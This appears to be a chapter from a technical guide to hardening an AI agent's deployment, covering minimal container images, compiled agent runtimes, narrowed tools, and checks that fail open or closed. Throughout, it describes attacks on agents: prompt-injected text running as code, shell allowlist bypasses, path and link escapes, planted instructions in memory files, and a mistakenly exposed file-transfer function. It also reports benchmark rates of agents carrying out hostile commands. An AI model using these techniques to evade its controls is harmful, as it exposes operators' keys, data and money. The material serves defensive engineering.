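A container's base image often includes far more than the application uses. INNOQ's *What are the problems with typical base images?* lists 121 packages in a Debian-based image for Java programs. They include the shell bash, the download tool curl and the package manager apt, which an intruder can use to install more tools. Images based on Alpine, a smaller Linux distribution, also contain a shell and a package manager. *The Cure is in the Cause* (2023) points out that every container built on such an image inherits its unneeded files, and that each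 added layer can bring more.

A minimal or "distroless" image contains the application and the files it depends on, without the rest of a Linux distribution. It has no shell, package manager or download tools. It may still have a language runtime, because an application written in Python can't start without one. Minimus, a vendor of minimal images, includes Python, Java or Node.js where the application needs it.

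These omissions matter once an attacker is running code inside the agent and wants to do more. The table shows how much depends on the language runtime.

| Attacker's next step | Ordinary image | Minimal image with Python | Minimal image without a language runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run other programs | a shell and hundreds of programs | Python can start programs, but few are left | the attacker's code must start programs itself, and few are left |
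| Download more tools | curl, apt | Python's web client | only the network code in the agent |
| Search the disk for keys | find, grep | Python's file functions | only the file code in the agent |

An article published by the CNCF, an industry foundation for container software, overlooks what malware can do with a language runtime alone. It discusses the JavaScript package "is", which attackers hijacked in July 2025 by phishing its maintainer. In ordinary containers, the malicious code found tools for downloading payloads, connecting to remote servers and persisting on the system. The article claims that without those tools "the impact is neutered". But a JavaScript package on a server runs inside a runtime such as Node.js, which has its own functions for files and network connections. Removing the shell therefore stops malware that calls a shell, but not malware written entirely in JavaScript.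 The article also credits minimal images with up to 70 per cent fewer security incidents, but gives no source.

### Building the shop's image

The first step is to list what the task needs. The shop's runtime is a Python program that starts one other program, `orders-report`, so it needs the Python interpreter, the libraries it imports, and `orders-report` with its own libraries. The runtime also needs some files that aren't programs. According to iximiuz Labs' *What's Inside Distroless Container Images*, an empty image lacks certificates for secure connections, time-zone data, user files and a `/tmp` directory. Without the certificates, the agent couldn't verify that it was talking to the real payment service.

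Some debloating tools list the files to keep by watching a container run, then discard the rest. Hassan, Tahir and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Container Debloaters*, tested one called SlimToolkit on seven applications. It cut image size by almost 79 per cent, but two of the applications no longer worked correctly. Such a tool may discard a file that the agent opens only when a payment fails, if no payment fails during the trial run. For an agent with a handful of tools, a list written by someone who knows the code is more reliable.

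The second step is to build the image from the list, which developers normally do in two stages. The first stage uses a compiler and a package manager to install the libraries, and the second starts from a minimal base and copies in only the results. Chainguard, another image vendor, offers separate development images with a shell and a package manager, which suit the first stage. Deleting programs from an ordinary image is a weaker method because it amounts to a blocklist, and any program the developer fails to think of stays in.

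The finished image also helps catch leftover shell strings. If a forgotten line still calls a program with `shell=True`, the call fails because the image has no shell. The shop should therefore run its full test suite in the final image as well as the development one.

The third step is to make the file system read-only, so that the kernel refuses any change to the image's files. This keeps `write_file` from replacing the runtime's own code. The runtime still needs some writable space for drafts and temporary files, and the fourth step is to forbid execution there. Linux has a mount option for this, `noexec`, which makes the kernel refuse to start any program file stored in the directory. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the settings look like this:

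```
docker run --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --user 10001 --cap-drop ALL shop-agent
```

The `--tmpfs` option creates a temporary directory in memory, capped here at 64 megabytes. The second line runs the agent as an ordinary user and drops its Linux capabilities, which are separate parts of administrator power. If drafts have to survive a restart, they need a separate mount, also with `noexec`. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on Kubernetes, combines a read-only file system, an ordinary user and dropped capabilities with an image pinned by digest. The digest is a hash of the image's contents, so nobody can substitute a different image under the same name.

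Mounting a directory with `noexec` blocks compiled programs there, but an image with an interpreter can still run scripts from it. The kernel checks the program file it is asked to start, and when Python runs a script from `/tmp`, that file is Python itself, which reads the script as data. Imports also bypass `noexec`. If a writable directory is on Python's import path, a module the model wrote there can run the next time Python starts. The operator has to keep writable directories off that path, including Python's working directory, which Python sometimes adds by itself.

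The last step is to check what remains. A package scanner can list installed packages, but it can miss files that a developer copied in by hand. A reviewer should also list every executable file and check whether its arguments or input could make it run commands or open arbitrary files. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends removing sensitive files along with unneeded tools. Passwords left over from the build are one example, because an attacker doesn't need a shell to read them.

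Later changes can undo this work. Dash0, a monitoring company, warns against deploying the "debug" versions of Google's distroless images, which put back BusyBox, a single program that acts as a shell and many common tools. Dash0 also notes that the regular versions inherit flaws in Debian's language runtimes and basic libraries, so operators still have to rebuild them on a schedule. The main everyday drawback is that operators can't log in to a misbehaving container to inspect it, so they depend on the logs and measurements the agent emits and have to decide in advance what it should record.

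### Code execution without a shell

An attacker may still be able to execute code in a container without a shell, because there are other ways to start programs and the attacker may not need to start any. When a flaw like the one in Semantic Kernel's filter lets hostile text run as Python, the code runs inside the agent's own process, which already has access to the shop's payment key.

Ordinary programs can also contain scripting features. Mouat's *Understanding attacker techniques in distroless containers* describes how early versions of Google's distroless images included the command-line program from OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The program had a shell-like mode that an attacker could use to read, write and execute files. Google has since removed it. A developer listing interpreters to exclude would be unlikely to think of an encryption tool. Similar features are common.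 For example, `find` can start a program for each file it finds, and `tar` can pass an archive to a helper program.

Even with all such programs removed, an attacker can still use the process's own memory. At the DEF CON 31 security conference, Carlos Polop and Yago Gutiérrez showed that an attacker already running code in an application could load more tools straight into its memory, even if the container had no shell and no writable file system. `noexec` doesn't prevent this, because it applies to files. Mouat works for Chainguard, which has an interest in minimal images, yet he accepts that the two layers of defence proved insufficient. He takes comfort that the technique requires an existing flaw that lets the attacker run code. That is reasonable for a web service, but an agent with `run_python` lets anyone who controls its model's output run code without any such flaw.

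An agent written in Python or JavaScript has to keep its interpreter even if it doesn't offer the model an interpreter as a tool. Deleting the parts of Python's standard library that start programs or load compiled code can break libraries the agent needs. It is also a form of blocklist, with the same weaknesses that defeated the filtered evaluators. Only an agent that needs no interpreter, such as a compiled program, avoids the problem.

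*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for agent code and warns against relying on program names. The sandbox can pass the command line of each program that starts to an operator's policy, but the paper treats this as a signal and not as containment, because hostile code can "rename or reimplement the tool". Its sample policy flags commands that mention curl, and then cuts off the network as the real control. Deleting curl from the image prevents hostile code from running a renamed copy, but a few lines of Python can download a file just as well. A team that wants to stop downloads therefore has to restrict the network, whichever programs it has removed.

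### What debloating research has measured

Researchers call the removal of unneeded code "debloating". Much of their work uses counts of known vulnerabilities and of reusable code fragments to support the claim that debloating improves security.

*Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) reports that trimming machine-learning containers removed between 66 and 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities found by scanning, depending on the container. Most of the original vulnerabilities were in generic packages rather than the machine-learning software, which is encouraging for agents because generic packages are the easiest to leave out. Having fewer reported vulnerabilities also reduces patching work. But a scanner reports flaws in any installed package, whether or not an attacker can reach them. Removing a vulnerable program that the agent never started does not make the first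 break-in harder, because an outsider could not have exploited that program before getting in.

The second count is of gadgets, short pieces of a program's existing machine code that an attacker who has corrupted its memory can chain together to do something new. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) argues that reducing this count hinders the attacker only if the removed gadgets were critical to an attack and no equivalents remain. Debloating can also introduce new gadgets, because the compiler produces different machine code from the shortened program. The total can therefore fall even when a gadget useful to an attacker has been added. For this reason, *CARVE* (2019), which presents a debloating tool, also measured expressivity, the range of operations that the remaining gadgets can perform. Expressivity fell in seven of twelve scenarios, stayed the same in three and rose in two.

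Both counts also assume that the shortened program still works. To check this, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, debloated eleven programs by hand. For each program they chose a feature to keep, such as serving static files for the web server nginx. Two researchers independently worked out which code that feature needed, and their decisions agreed closely. They then compared the hand-made versions with the output of seven automatic tools, and examined an eighth tool's output without scoring it.

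Some of the tools removed too much code and others too little. Three of them run the program on test cases and delete code that the tests don't appear to need. On average they removed between 55 and 73 per cent of the necessary lines, and in the worst case 94 per cent. Three others analyse the code without running it. They removed almost nothing that the program needed, but on average kept 77 per cent of the functions they should have removed. A hybrid tool fell in between.

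The removed code often included safeguards. One tool, Chisel, removed a check from the file-deletion program `rm`, which could then keep deleting files after an error reading the directory tree. Another, Blade, removed the code that makes `rm` skip a directory's links to itself and its parent. During Blade's tests, the resulting program deleted the container's own `/bin` directory. Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests wouldn't fully solve this, because some error handling runs only when the operating system fails, which test suites don't simulate.

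In a comparison of ten debloating tools on twenty benchmarks, only 13 per cent of attempts produced a sound program. Debloating typically brought no significant improvement in security by the measures used.

This evidence is mostly about removing code from individual programs, and it gives teams good reason not to do that automatically. Leaving out a whole program is safer, because calls to a missing program fail visibly, while a program that has lost a safety check may appear to work. Neither count measures how much an attacker's success rate falls when the shell is removed. A minimal image probably stops attacks that depend on the missing tools and slows down the rest.

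### Which agents can do without interpreters

How much an operator can remove depends mainly on whether the agent's job includes running code that nobody has seen in advance.

| Agent | What it must be able to run | What its image can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or booking agent | a few fixed programs, or none | shell, download tools and compilers; the language runtime too, if the agent itself doesn't need one |
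| Data-analysis agent | Python with chosen libraries, or a restricted interpreter | shell, package manager and compilers |
| Coding agent | compilers, package managers, test runners and usually a shell | very little |

The shop's agent belongs in the first row, and its customers lose nothing when interpreters are removed. The data-analysis agent can work from an image with libraries that a developer installed beforehand, but the image needs a new build whenever an analyst needs another library.

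A coding agent needs its interpreters. Wang and Zheng note that a single task may call `npm install`, `pytest`, curl or generated Python dozens of times a minute. A test runner executes whatever code is in the project, so it is as useful to an attacker as a shell. Bilal and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they removed code from individual programs. They cut nginx by 56 per cent but the text editor `sed` by only 8 per cent, because they had chosen to keep its ability to run scripts, and a script may use any of the program's features. The operator of a coding agent can still keep the agent runtime and its keys in a minimal image and run the compilers in a separate, confined environment.

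Some published agent containers are less locked down than they look. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave agents the source code of programs with known bugs and asked for input files that would crash the programs. The agents' container had no compiler, no Python interpreter and no internet access. Its root file system was read-only, and agents could write only to the task directory and two temporary directories. But the container kept bash, which was one of the agents' four tools. The agents submitted 3,501 distinct input files over 360 runs, so the lack of Python didn't stop them from constructing data.

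The researchers imposed the restrictions for the sake of the experiment, not for security. A separate server tested the submitted files. The researchers left out build tools because an agent that could compile the program would have tested its files privately, and the number of submissions would no longer have reflected its strategy. They limited the writable space because the smallest model had filled a disk in a preliminary run.

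Even for that purpose, the removal was incomplete. In one of the ten tasks, the project's files included a compiled copy of the target program, left over from an earlier build. In 27 of the 36 runs on that task, the agent found the copy and ran it. An inventory of the image wouldn't have shown the copy, because it came in with the task's data. Mounting the task directory with `noexec` would have stopped the agents from running it from there, but an ordinary coding agent couldn't work under that setting because it has to run the programs it compiles.

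## Compiling the agent into a single binary

The agent runtime is a Python program, so the shop's image still contains a Python interpreter, and hostile text that reaches a forgotten `eval` can run as code. The shop can remove the interpreter by rewriting the runtime in a compiled language such as Go or Rust. The compiler translates the source code into machine code and writes it to a single file, a binary, which the processor runs directly.

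### What changes when the agent is one file

The Python version loads many source files when it starts, so `write_file` could plant code that runs later. A compiled agent doesn't read source files, so writing one has no effect. Its image needs only the binary, `orders-report` and a few data files such as certificates. If `orders-report` isn't a script, the `noexec` mount also protects better, because the image has no interpreter to run scripts from `/tmp`.

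An attacker may still be able to replace the binary. Linux blocks writes to a program's file while the program is running, but anyone with write access to the directory can delete the file and put another in its place, so the shop still needs the read-only file system.

The shop can also sign the binary, which attaches cryptographic proof of who released it. An ordinary Linux kernel runs unsigned programs, so the shop has to check the signature when it deploys the agent or turn on a kernel feature that checks it. Signatures can help distinguish genuine releases from those of impostors. In February 2026 the maintainers of ZeroClaw, a personal agent written in Rust, warned that a copy of their repository and two websites were impersonating the project. They recognise only `zeroclaw-labs/zeroclaw` on GitHub as official.

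A compiled agent loads fewer separate packages because the compiler has already built the libraries into the binary. In OpenClaw, which runs on Node.js, a settings file in the agent's workspace could change which package manager was used for its bundled dependencies, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53846* (2026). An agent that installs nothing after the build has no installation step for an attacker to redirect. But if the build downloads a hostile library, that library becomes part of the binary and is signed with it.

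### Four separate properties

People often credit "compiled" agents with four properties that don't depend on one another.

Ahead-of-time compilation produces a program's machine code before the developer ships it. Node.js normally produces some machine code while the program runs, so it needs permission to create executable memory. An operator can usually deny that permission to a program compiled ahead of time, which blocks one way of loading an attack tool straight into memory.

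Static linking copies a program's libraries into its binary, so the program doesn't have to look for them on disk each time it starts. A dynamically linked program does, and an attacker who controls its environment variables may be able to make it load an extra library.

Memory safety means that a program can't read or write outside the memory it has set aside for a value. C lacks this protection. Python, JavaScript, Rust and Go provide it, apart from code marked "unsafe" in Rust and some errors in Go when threads share data. A team that rewrites a JavaScript agent in Rust therefore gains little memory safety in its own code, but it removes Node.js, which contains a large amount of C++, from the trusted computing base.

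In a closed world, the finished build contains all the code the program will ever execute, and no new code can load at run time.

| Program | Compiled ahead of time | Statically linked | Memory-safe | Closed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python agent | no | no | its own code, but not its C libraries | no |
| C program with a plugin folder | yes | no | no | no |
| Go program with no C code, plugins or interpreter | yes | yes | mostly | yes |
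| Java program built as a native image | yes | optional | its Java code | yes, by default |

The difference between an open and a closed world is clearest in Java. A Java program normally runs on a virtual machine that can load more classes at any time, including classes that didn't exist when the developer built the program. GraalVM Native Image, a compiler for Java, removes this ability. It starts from the program's first function and finds every class and function reachable from it, directly or indirectly. It compiles these, adds supporting code such as a garbage collector, and discards the rest.

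Some Java programs look up classes by names computed at run time, which the compiler can't always predict. The developer has to list these classes in a configuration file, or the lookups fail. GraalVM has a tool that records lookups during a trial run, but it misses any that the run doesn't trigger, much as automatic debloaters miss files that a container seldom opens.

The list also limits an attacker. If hostile data names a class for the program to construct, the program can construct it only if the developer listed it for that purpose. Writing a new class file to disk doesn't help the attacker, because nothing will load it. However, the closed world doesn't restrict misuse of code already in the image. If the developer compiles in a JavaScript engine, it will run any JavaScript that reaches it, because the compiler treats that text as data.

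A single file can still contain an interpreter. For example, Node.js has a feature that packages a script inside a copy of Node.js itself. The result looks like a compiled program and has no loose source files to alter, but calls to `eval` still work. A reviewer should therefore also check what the file contains.

### OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) catalogues the OpenClaw family, a rare case of similar agents written in different languages. OpenClaw itself is in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type annotations. ZeroClaw, IronClaw and ZeptoClaw are among the Rust versions, and PicoClaw, from the hardware company Sipeed, is in Go.

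OpenClaw is about as far from a closed world as an agent can be. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) notes that agents of this type can extend themselves by installing skills from a marketplace or by modifying their own code. Compilation prevents an agent from modifying its own code, at least if it has no access to a compiler.

ZeroClaw's developers advertise its size and speed. An early copy of its README lists a 3.4 MB binary that used about 7.3 MB of memory to print the help text, compared with 394 MB for OpenClaw. The README for version 0.6.9 lists a binary of about 8.8 MB and memory use of less than 5 MB. The developers made these measurements themselves, on commands that print help or status, so the figures don't measure an agent at work. They also have no direct bearing on security, because a small program can still delete a customer database.

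The number of tools is more informative, and it has grown quickly. The early README lists eight tools, one of them optional. In March, *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) counted 35 in a code base of 129,040 lines. The later README names about ten and adds "70+ more". All three lists include a shell.

ZeroClaw's controls on that shell include a command allowlist and, by default, a request for approval before riskier actions. But by default it also runs commands directly on the host, and the sample allowlist in the early README includes `npm` and `cargo`, which can both run code supplied by the project they work on. Because `npm` needs Node.js, an attacker who gets an `npm` call past the controls has a JavaScript runtime, even though the agent itself contains none.

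### Which attack steps compilation stops

The table assumes a binary that contains no general-purpose interpreter and sits on a read-only file system.

| Attack step | Does compilation stop it? |
|---|---|
| Run injected text as Python or JavaScript inside the agent | yes |
| Alter the agent's source files | yes |
| Plant a module for the agent to load at its next start | yes, if the world is closed |
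| Redirect a package installation at run time | yes, if the agent installs nothing |
| Corrupt the agent's memory | no; this depends on the language and its unsafe parts |
| Put SQL into a search term | no; the database still parses it |
| Run a command through the shell tool | no |
| Reach a file outside the workspace through a link | no |
| Plant instructions in the agent's memory files | no |
| Install a hostile plugin | no, if the agent accepts plugins |
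| Request a fraudulent refund | no |

Compilation stops attack steps that add to or change the agent's code, but attackers can still misuse functions the developer included on purpose.

### Flaws in the compiled agents

The security record of the compiled agents fits this division. PicoClaw has a filter in front of its tool for running shell commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-36045* (2026) reports that the filter was an incomplete blocklist of eight text patterns. OSV's *CVE-2026-36045* (2026) rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10.

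ZeptoClaw's developers combined an allowlist with a blocklist. GitLab's *GHSA-5wp8-q9mx-8jx8* (2026) describes how attackers could bypass both, even in strict mode. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25515* (2026), which rates the flaw 10 out of 10, traces part of it to an allowlist that checked only the first word of the command. The rest of the line then went to a shell, which could run a second command contained in it. Snowflake's Cortex agent failed in much the same way. NVD's *CVE-2026-53866* (2026) records a related flaw in OpenClaw, where commands written in a certain way skipped the allowlist check. Rust's compiler can't catch such mistakes, because passing text to a shell is a valid operation.

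Many agents also check that a file path lies inside the workspace and then open it as a separate step, which may let an attacker change what the path refers to in between. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes this fault in OpenClaw's file reading, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32232* (2026) lists it among three path faults in ZeptoClaw. A NixOS record reports a check-then-use fault in PicoClaw's command tool. The usual fix is to open the file first and then check the opened file.

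That repair would not fix another of ZeptoClaw's faults. A hard link is a second name for an existing file, so a link inside the workspace can refer to a file that also has a name outside it. GCVE's *GHSA-2m67-cxxq-c3h8* explains that ZeptoClaw accepted such links until version 0.7.6. A hard link can't refer to a file on another file system, so an operator can prevent the problem by putting the workspace on its own file system.

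Advisory counts are a poor way to rank the agents, because popular projects attract more people looking for flaws. Pirch and colleagues put OpenClaw's total at more than 100 by May 2026, five of them critical, but by then the project had over 360,000 stars on GitHub. The types of flaw are more informative than the totals. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes two mistakes that a programmer could also make in Rust. An allowlist matched changeable usernames instead of permanent account numbers, and a chat handler treated any sender as authorised.

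### The April 2026 evaluation

In April 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues ran the broadest test of the OpenClaw family, reported in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the usual course of an intrusion, from scouting the network to destroying data. They tried them on OpenClaw and five commercial products and counted how often each attack succeeded.

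| Product | Supplier | Discovery | Credential access | Data exfiltration | All 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 48% | 7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| OpenClaw | open source | 55% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 76% | 21% | 13% | 29.6% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 69% | 14% | 0% | 40.8% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 76% | 57% | 13% | 49.5% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 83% | 86% | 80% | 54.9% |

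Every product was weak against "Discovery" commands, which explore the machine and its network. Wang and colleagues explain that these commands look like routine troubleshooting. The totals are hard to interpret because some of the successes were nearly harmless. One AutoClaw example is a chain of commands that each printed a word. The figures are a better measure of how readily an agent carries out suspicious requests than of damage.

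The products also ran on different models. The OpenClaw row is for GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. OpenClaw was also tested with Kimi K2.5, which allows a closer comparison with KimiClaw, a product that builds on OpenClaw and uses the same model. OpenClaw failed 50 of the 205 cases (24 per cent) and KimiClaw failed 84 (41 per cent). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's more permissive framework.

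None of the six is a rewrite in a compiled language. The five commercial products are all versions of OpenClaw or services built on it, and QClaw's desktop client uses Electron, which packages an application with a JavaScript engine. The evaluation therefore can't show whether compilation makes an agent safer, and a controlled comparison is missing. It would need to give a Node.js agent and a compiled agent the same model, tools and settings, since the KimiClaw result suggests that settings alone can move the total by 17 percentage points. It would also need to include attacks that try to alter the agent's code, because most of the successful attacks that Wang and colleagues list are shell commands, which a compiled agent with a shell tool could run just as well.

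Two other studies do include Rust agents. Pirch and colleagues examined the Rust agent IronClaw alongside OpenClaw, the Python agent Nanobot and NemoClaw, Nvidia's secure wrapper. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. They also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles input, so an attacker who takes over that code can skip the permission check. Both faults are architectural, and IronClaw has them even though it is written in Rust.

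*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests automated attacks on agents including ZeroClaw. One part of the benchmark measures whether an attacker can plant lasting instructions in the Markdown files that an agent reads into its prompt. With GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded against OpenClaw in 67 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the file, and against Nanobot in 53 to 63 per cent. ZeroClaw loads files with the same names into its prompt. They are plain text and the agent must be able to update them, so neither compilation nor a read-only binary protects them.

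### Patching, inspection and extension

A static binary is harder to patch. If a shared encryption library has a flaw, the operator of a dynamically linked agent can often install the corrected library and restart, but the operator of a static binary has to rebuild it or wait for the supplier to do so. With a script, the operator can correct a faulty line directly. Rebuilding also takes more resources than running the agent. ZeroClaw is advertised as running on a $10 board, but compiling it requires at least 2 GB of memory and swap space and 6 GB of free disk.

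Suppliers can take a long time to fix flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6987* (2026) reports a command injection in PicoClaw's web launcher and notes that the project hadn't responded to an early warning. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16085* (2026) describes a less serious flaw. A bot closed the report of that flaw as "not planned", as also happened with the fault in PicoClaw's command tool. A team that adopts a small compiled agent should make sure it can build the agent from source and apply its own fixes.

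A single binary is harder to inspect because package scanners usually find libraries by looking for package files, which a binary may not have. Go records a list of its modules inside the binary, where a scanner can read it. Rust doesn't do this by default, so the team has to add the list with an extra tool or publish it separately. Even with a complete list, to know what the binary does, a reviewer needs the matching source code and some assurance that the binary was built from it.

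A closed world is hardest to keep when users want to extend the agent. Each new tool requires a new build, and add-ons are much of the appeal of personal agents. ZeroClaw Labs runs a plugin registry with an install command and hosts a list of community plugins that it doesn't audit. A program that accepts plugins after the build no longer has a closed world, whatever language its core is written in.

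How much this matters depends on where the plugin runs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes OpenClaw-style plugins as privileged extensions that load into the runtime's own process, where they can reach everything the runtime can. According to a second NixOS record, OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.22 could load untrusted plugins from the workspace in setup mode. A plugin compiled to WebAssembly can call only the functions that the host gives it, which limits the damage it can do but adds a WebAssembly engine to the trusted computing base.

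The shop can avoid plugins altogether. Its agent has a short list of tools that rarely changes, so making a new build for each change takes little work, and a programmer reviews the tool before it ships. A company whose staff add their own integrations every week would probably find it unworkable to compile them all into the binary, and would do better to run them as separate processes with their own limited permissions.

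## Narrowing the tools and permissions the model can reach

Compiling the agent does not change its tools, so an attacker can still call `read_file` with any path and `send_mail` with any recipient. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each component only the authority its task requires. Giving a tool fewer and narrower parameters limits what an attacker can do with it.

### From a file reader to "fetch attachment by number"

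The shop gave its agent `read_file` to view the photographs and invoices that customers attach to their mail. The tool can also read the rest of the disk, which the agent doesn't need for that job.

An engineer starts by finding out what the agent uses the general file-reading tool for. Suppose the engineer finds three uses in the logs: opening attachments, rereading the returns policy and looking at saved drafts. The policy is short enough to go into the standing instructions, and the runtime can save and load drafts without involving the model. Only opening attachments still requires a tool, so the shop can remove general file reading. It has to delete the function from the dispatcher's list as well as from the prompt, because an attacker can make the model write the name of a tool that isn't in the prompt.

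If the agent also needed product manuals, the shop should split the file reader into two tools. A single reader would need one rule that covered both directories. With separate tools, the agent can open any manual while handling any customer's message, but can open only the attachments to that message.

The engineer then removes every argument that the runtime can fill in itself. The table shows how this changes the attachment tool.

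| Version | What the model chooses | What an attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file(path)` | any path | every file the server account can read |
| `read_attachment(path)` | a path in the attachments directory | all customers' attachments |
| `fetch_attachment(message, number)` | a message and a position in its list | all customers' attachments |
| `fetch_attachment(number)` | a position in the current message's list | attachments of the current message |

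The third version looks safer than the second because it has no path, but it exposes the same files. The improvement comes in the last row, where the runtime supplies the message. In code, the finished tool is short:

```python
def fetch_attachment(number, message, budget):
    if type(number) is not int:
        raise Refused("not a whole number")
    if not 1 <= number <= len(message.attachments):
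        raise Refused("no such attachment")
    item = message.attachments[number - 1]
    budget.spend(item.size)
    return store.read(item.storage_id)
```

The model supplies only `number`. The runtime fills in `message` and `budget`.

The attachment still has a path on disk, and strangers must not be able to choose it. Senders name their own attachments, and a name can contain `..`, which refers to the parent directory, so the runtime saves each attachment under a random identifier. As a second safeguard, `store.read` follows every `..` and every link to find the file's final location before checking the path, because a path can begin in the right directory and end elsewhere. The check should also compare whole directory names, because `/data/attachments-old` begins with the same characters as `/data/attachments`. If an attacker could change the directory between the check and the read,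 the function would also need the fix for the compiled agents' check-then-use faults.

The call to `budget.spend` raises an error once the agent has read, say, 20 megabytes for one message. Limits on amounts and rates matter more for tools that move money. If the shop only caps each refund at 100 euros, 500 hostile emails can cost it 50,000 euros. A daily cap of 1,000 euros on automatic refunds limits the loss no matter how many emails arrive. The runtime has to keep the running total outside the conversation, since every new email starts a new one. It also has to check and update the total in one operation, or two simultaneous refunds can both pass when there is room for only one. However, an attacker can use up a shared limit, leaving honest customers to wait for a member of staff.

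Finally, the function denies access by default. A wrong type, a missing attachment or an exhausted budget raises an error before the last line, so the model receives no file. A programmer could undo this protection by catching the error and returning the attachment anyway, for example when its size is unknown.

The other tools shrink in the same way. With `run_python` and `run_shell` already gone, nine tools become four.

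| Original tool | After narrowing | What the runtime now decides |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | removed | which message the agent handles |
| `search_orders` | price limits only | whose orders to search |
| `issue_refund` | `refund_order(order)` | the amount, and whether the order qualifies |
| `read_file` | `fetch_attachment(number)` | the message and the file's location |
| `write_file` | removed | where drafts are stored |
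| `http_get` | removed | nothing, since the task never needed it |
| `send_mail` | `reply(body)` | recipient and subject |

These limits hold only while the attacker can't run code inside the agent's process, where the payment key is. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes protecting the key by having a custom tool pass the request to a service outside the agent's security boundary, which makes the authenticated call. If the shop moves the payment key and the daily total into a separate refund service, code running in the agent's process can ask for refunds but can't exceed the limit.

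Narrowing a tool doesn't make its output trustworthy. An attacker can still hide instructions in an invoice that `fetch_attachment` reads, but those instructions can now influence only later calls to `fetch_attachment` and the three other remaining tools.

### A file-transfer function advertised by mistake

These restrictions fail if the model can call a function that developers exposed to it by mistake, as happened in Semantic Kernel (CVE-2026-25592).

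The framework has a plugin that lets an agent run Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. The code can't access the host, the machine the agent runs on. The plugin also includes two helper functions that run on the host, one to upload files to the sandbox and one to download files from it. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper with `[KernelFunction]`, the attribute that exposes a function and its parameters to the model.

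One of those parameters set where the helper saved the file on the host, and the helper accepted any path. An attacker who controlled the model's output could therefore create a file in the sandbox and have it saved anywhere the agent's account could write. As with the shop's `write_file`, a file in the wrong directory can later run as a program. The sandbox itself worked, but the helper gave the model a way around it. According to Microsoft, the upload helper also accepted any local path in both the .NET and Python versions, so injected text could cause the agent to copy the host's keys into the sandbox.

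MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (6 February 2026) rates the flaw 10 out of 10 and classifies it as a failure to restrict a path. Microsoft says the root cause was exposing the download helper to the model. Its main fix was to remove the attribute that exposed the helper, so only code that a developer deliberately writes can call it. Microsoft says this change alone breaks the whole attack.

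The developers also added a check that resolves the download path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. It uses .NET's `Path.GetFullPath`, which removes `..` but doesn't follow links, so a team that keeps links in a permitted directory needs a further check. Uploads received similar protection, but teams have to turn it on after upgrading. For those who couldn't upgrade at once, MITRE lists as a workaround a filter that compares the path in each transfer call with an allowlist.

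The .NET fix is in version 1.71.0. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. Python teams on 1.39.4, which patches the search-filter flaw (CVE-2026-26030), have both fixes.

Withdrawing the function was a better fix than checking its path, because the check has to be right about every path an attacker can think of. A reviewer could easily have missed the original mistake, since one extra attribute changes nothing when a developer's own code calls the function. A build test could catch it by comparing the tool names and parameters that the runtime sends to the model with a human-approved list. It would also detect a library upgrade that adds a tool.

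### Checks that fail open and checks that fail closed

Sometimes a check returns no result because a service times out, a setting is missing or the checking code crashes. The check fails open if the runtime then allows the action and fails closed if the runtime blocks it.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of two agent runtimes that restricted the model's permissions differently in spring 2026. OpenClaw denied shell commands by default, permitted six listed ones and checked for code passed directly to an interpreter. A person could approve exceptions, which expired after 30 minutes. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, relied more on a language model as a safety checker. If the checker was switched off, hadn't started properly or had no policy to apply, the action went ahead. Approvals didn't expire, and one mode approved every tool call.

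Li and colleagues also ran both runtimes with the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated mail, calendar, document, file-storage and chat services. They used 20 ordinary tasks to measure success. Another 24 tempted the agent to do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential figures, and a run counted as unsafe if the agent did so. Some runs included instructions for using the services, some a page of ten safety and working rules, and some both. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

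| Guidance given to the model | Unsafe runs, OpenClaw | Unsafe runs, Gemini CLI | Ordinary tasks completed, OpenClaw / Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% / 2% |
| Service instructions | 18% (11–27) | 48% (34–63) | 22% / 26% |
| Rules | 17% (9–27) | 13% (5–22) | 26% / 27% |
| Both | 23% (11–35) | 33% (21–47) | 39% / 41% |

The agents in the top row did no harm only because they couldn't do their jobs. With service instructions alone, the gap is large, and Li and colleagues attribute it to Gemini CLI's fail-open design. The other rows give this explanation less support. With both kinds of guidance, the intervals overlap, and with the rules alone, Gemini CLI had the lower rate.

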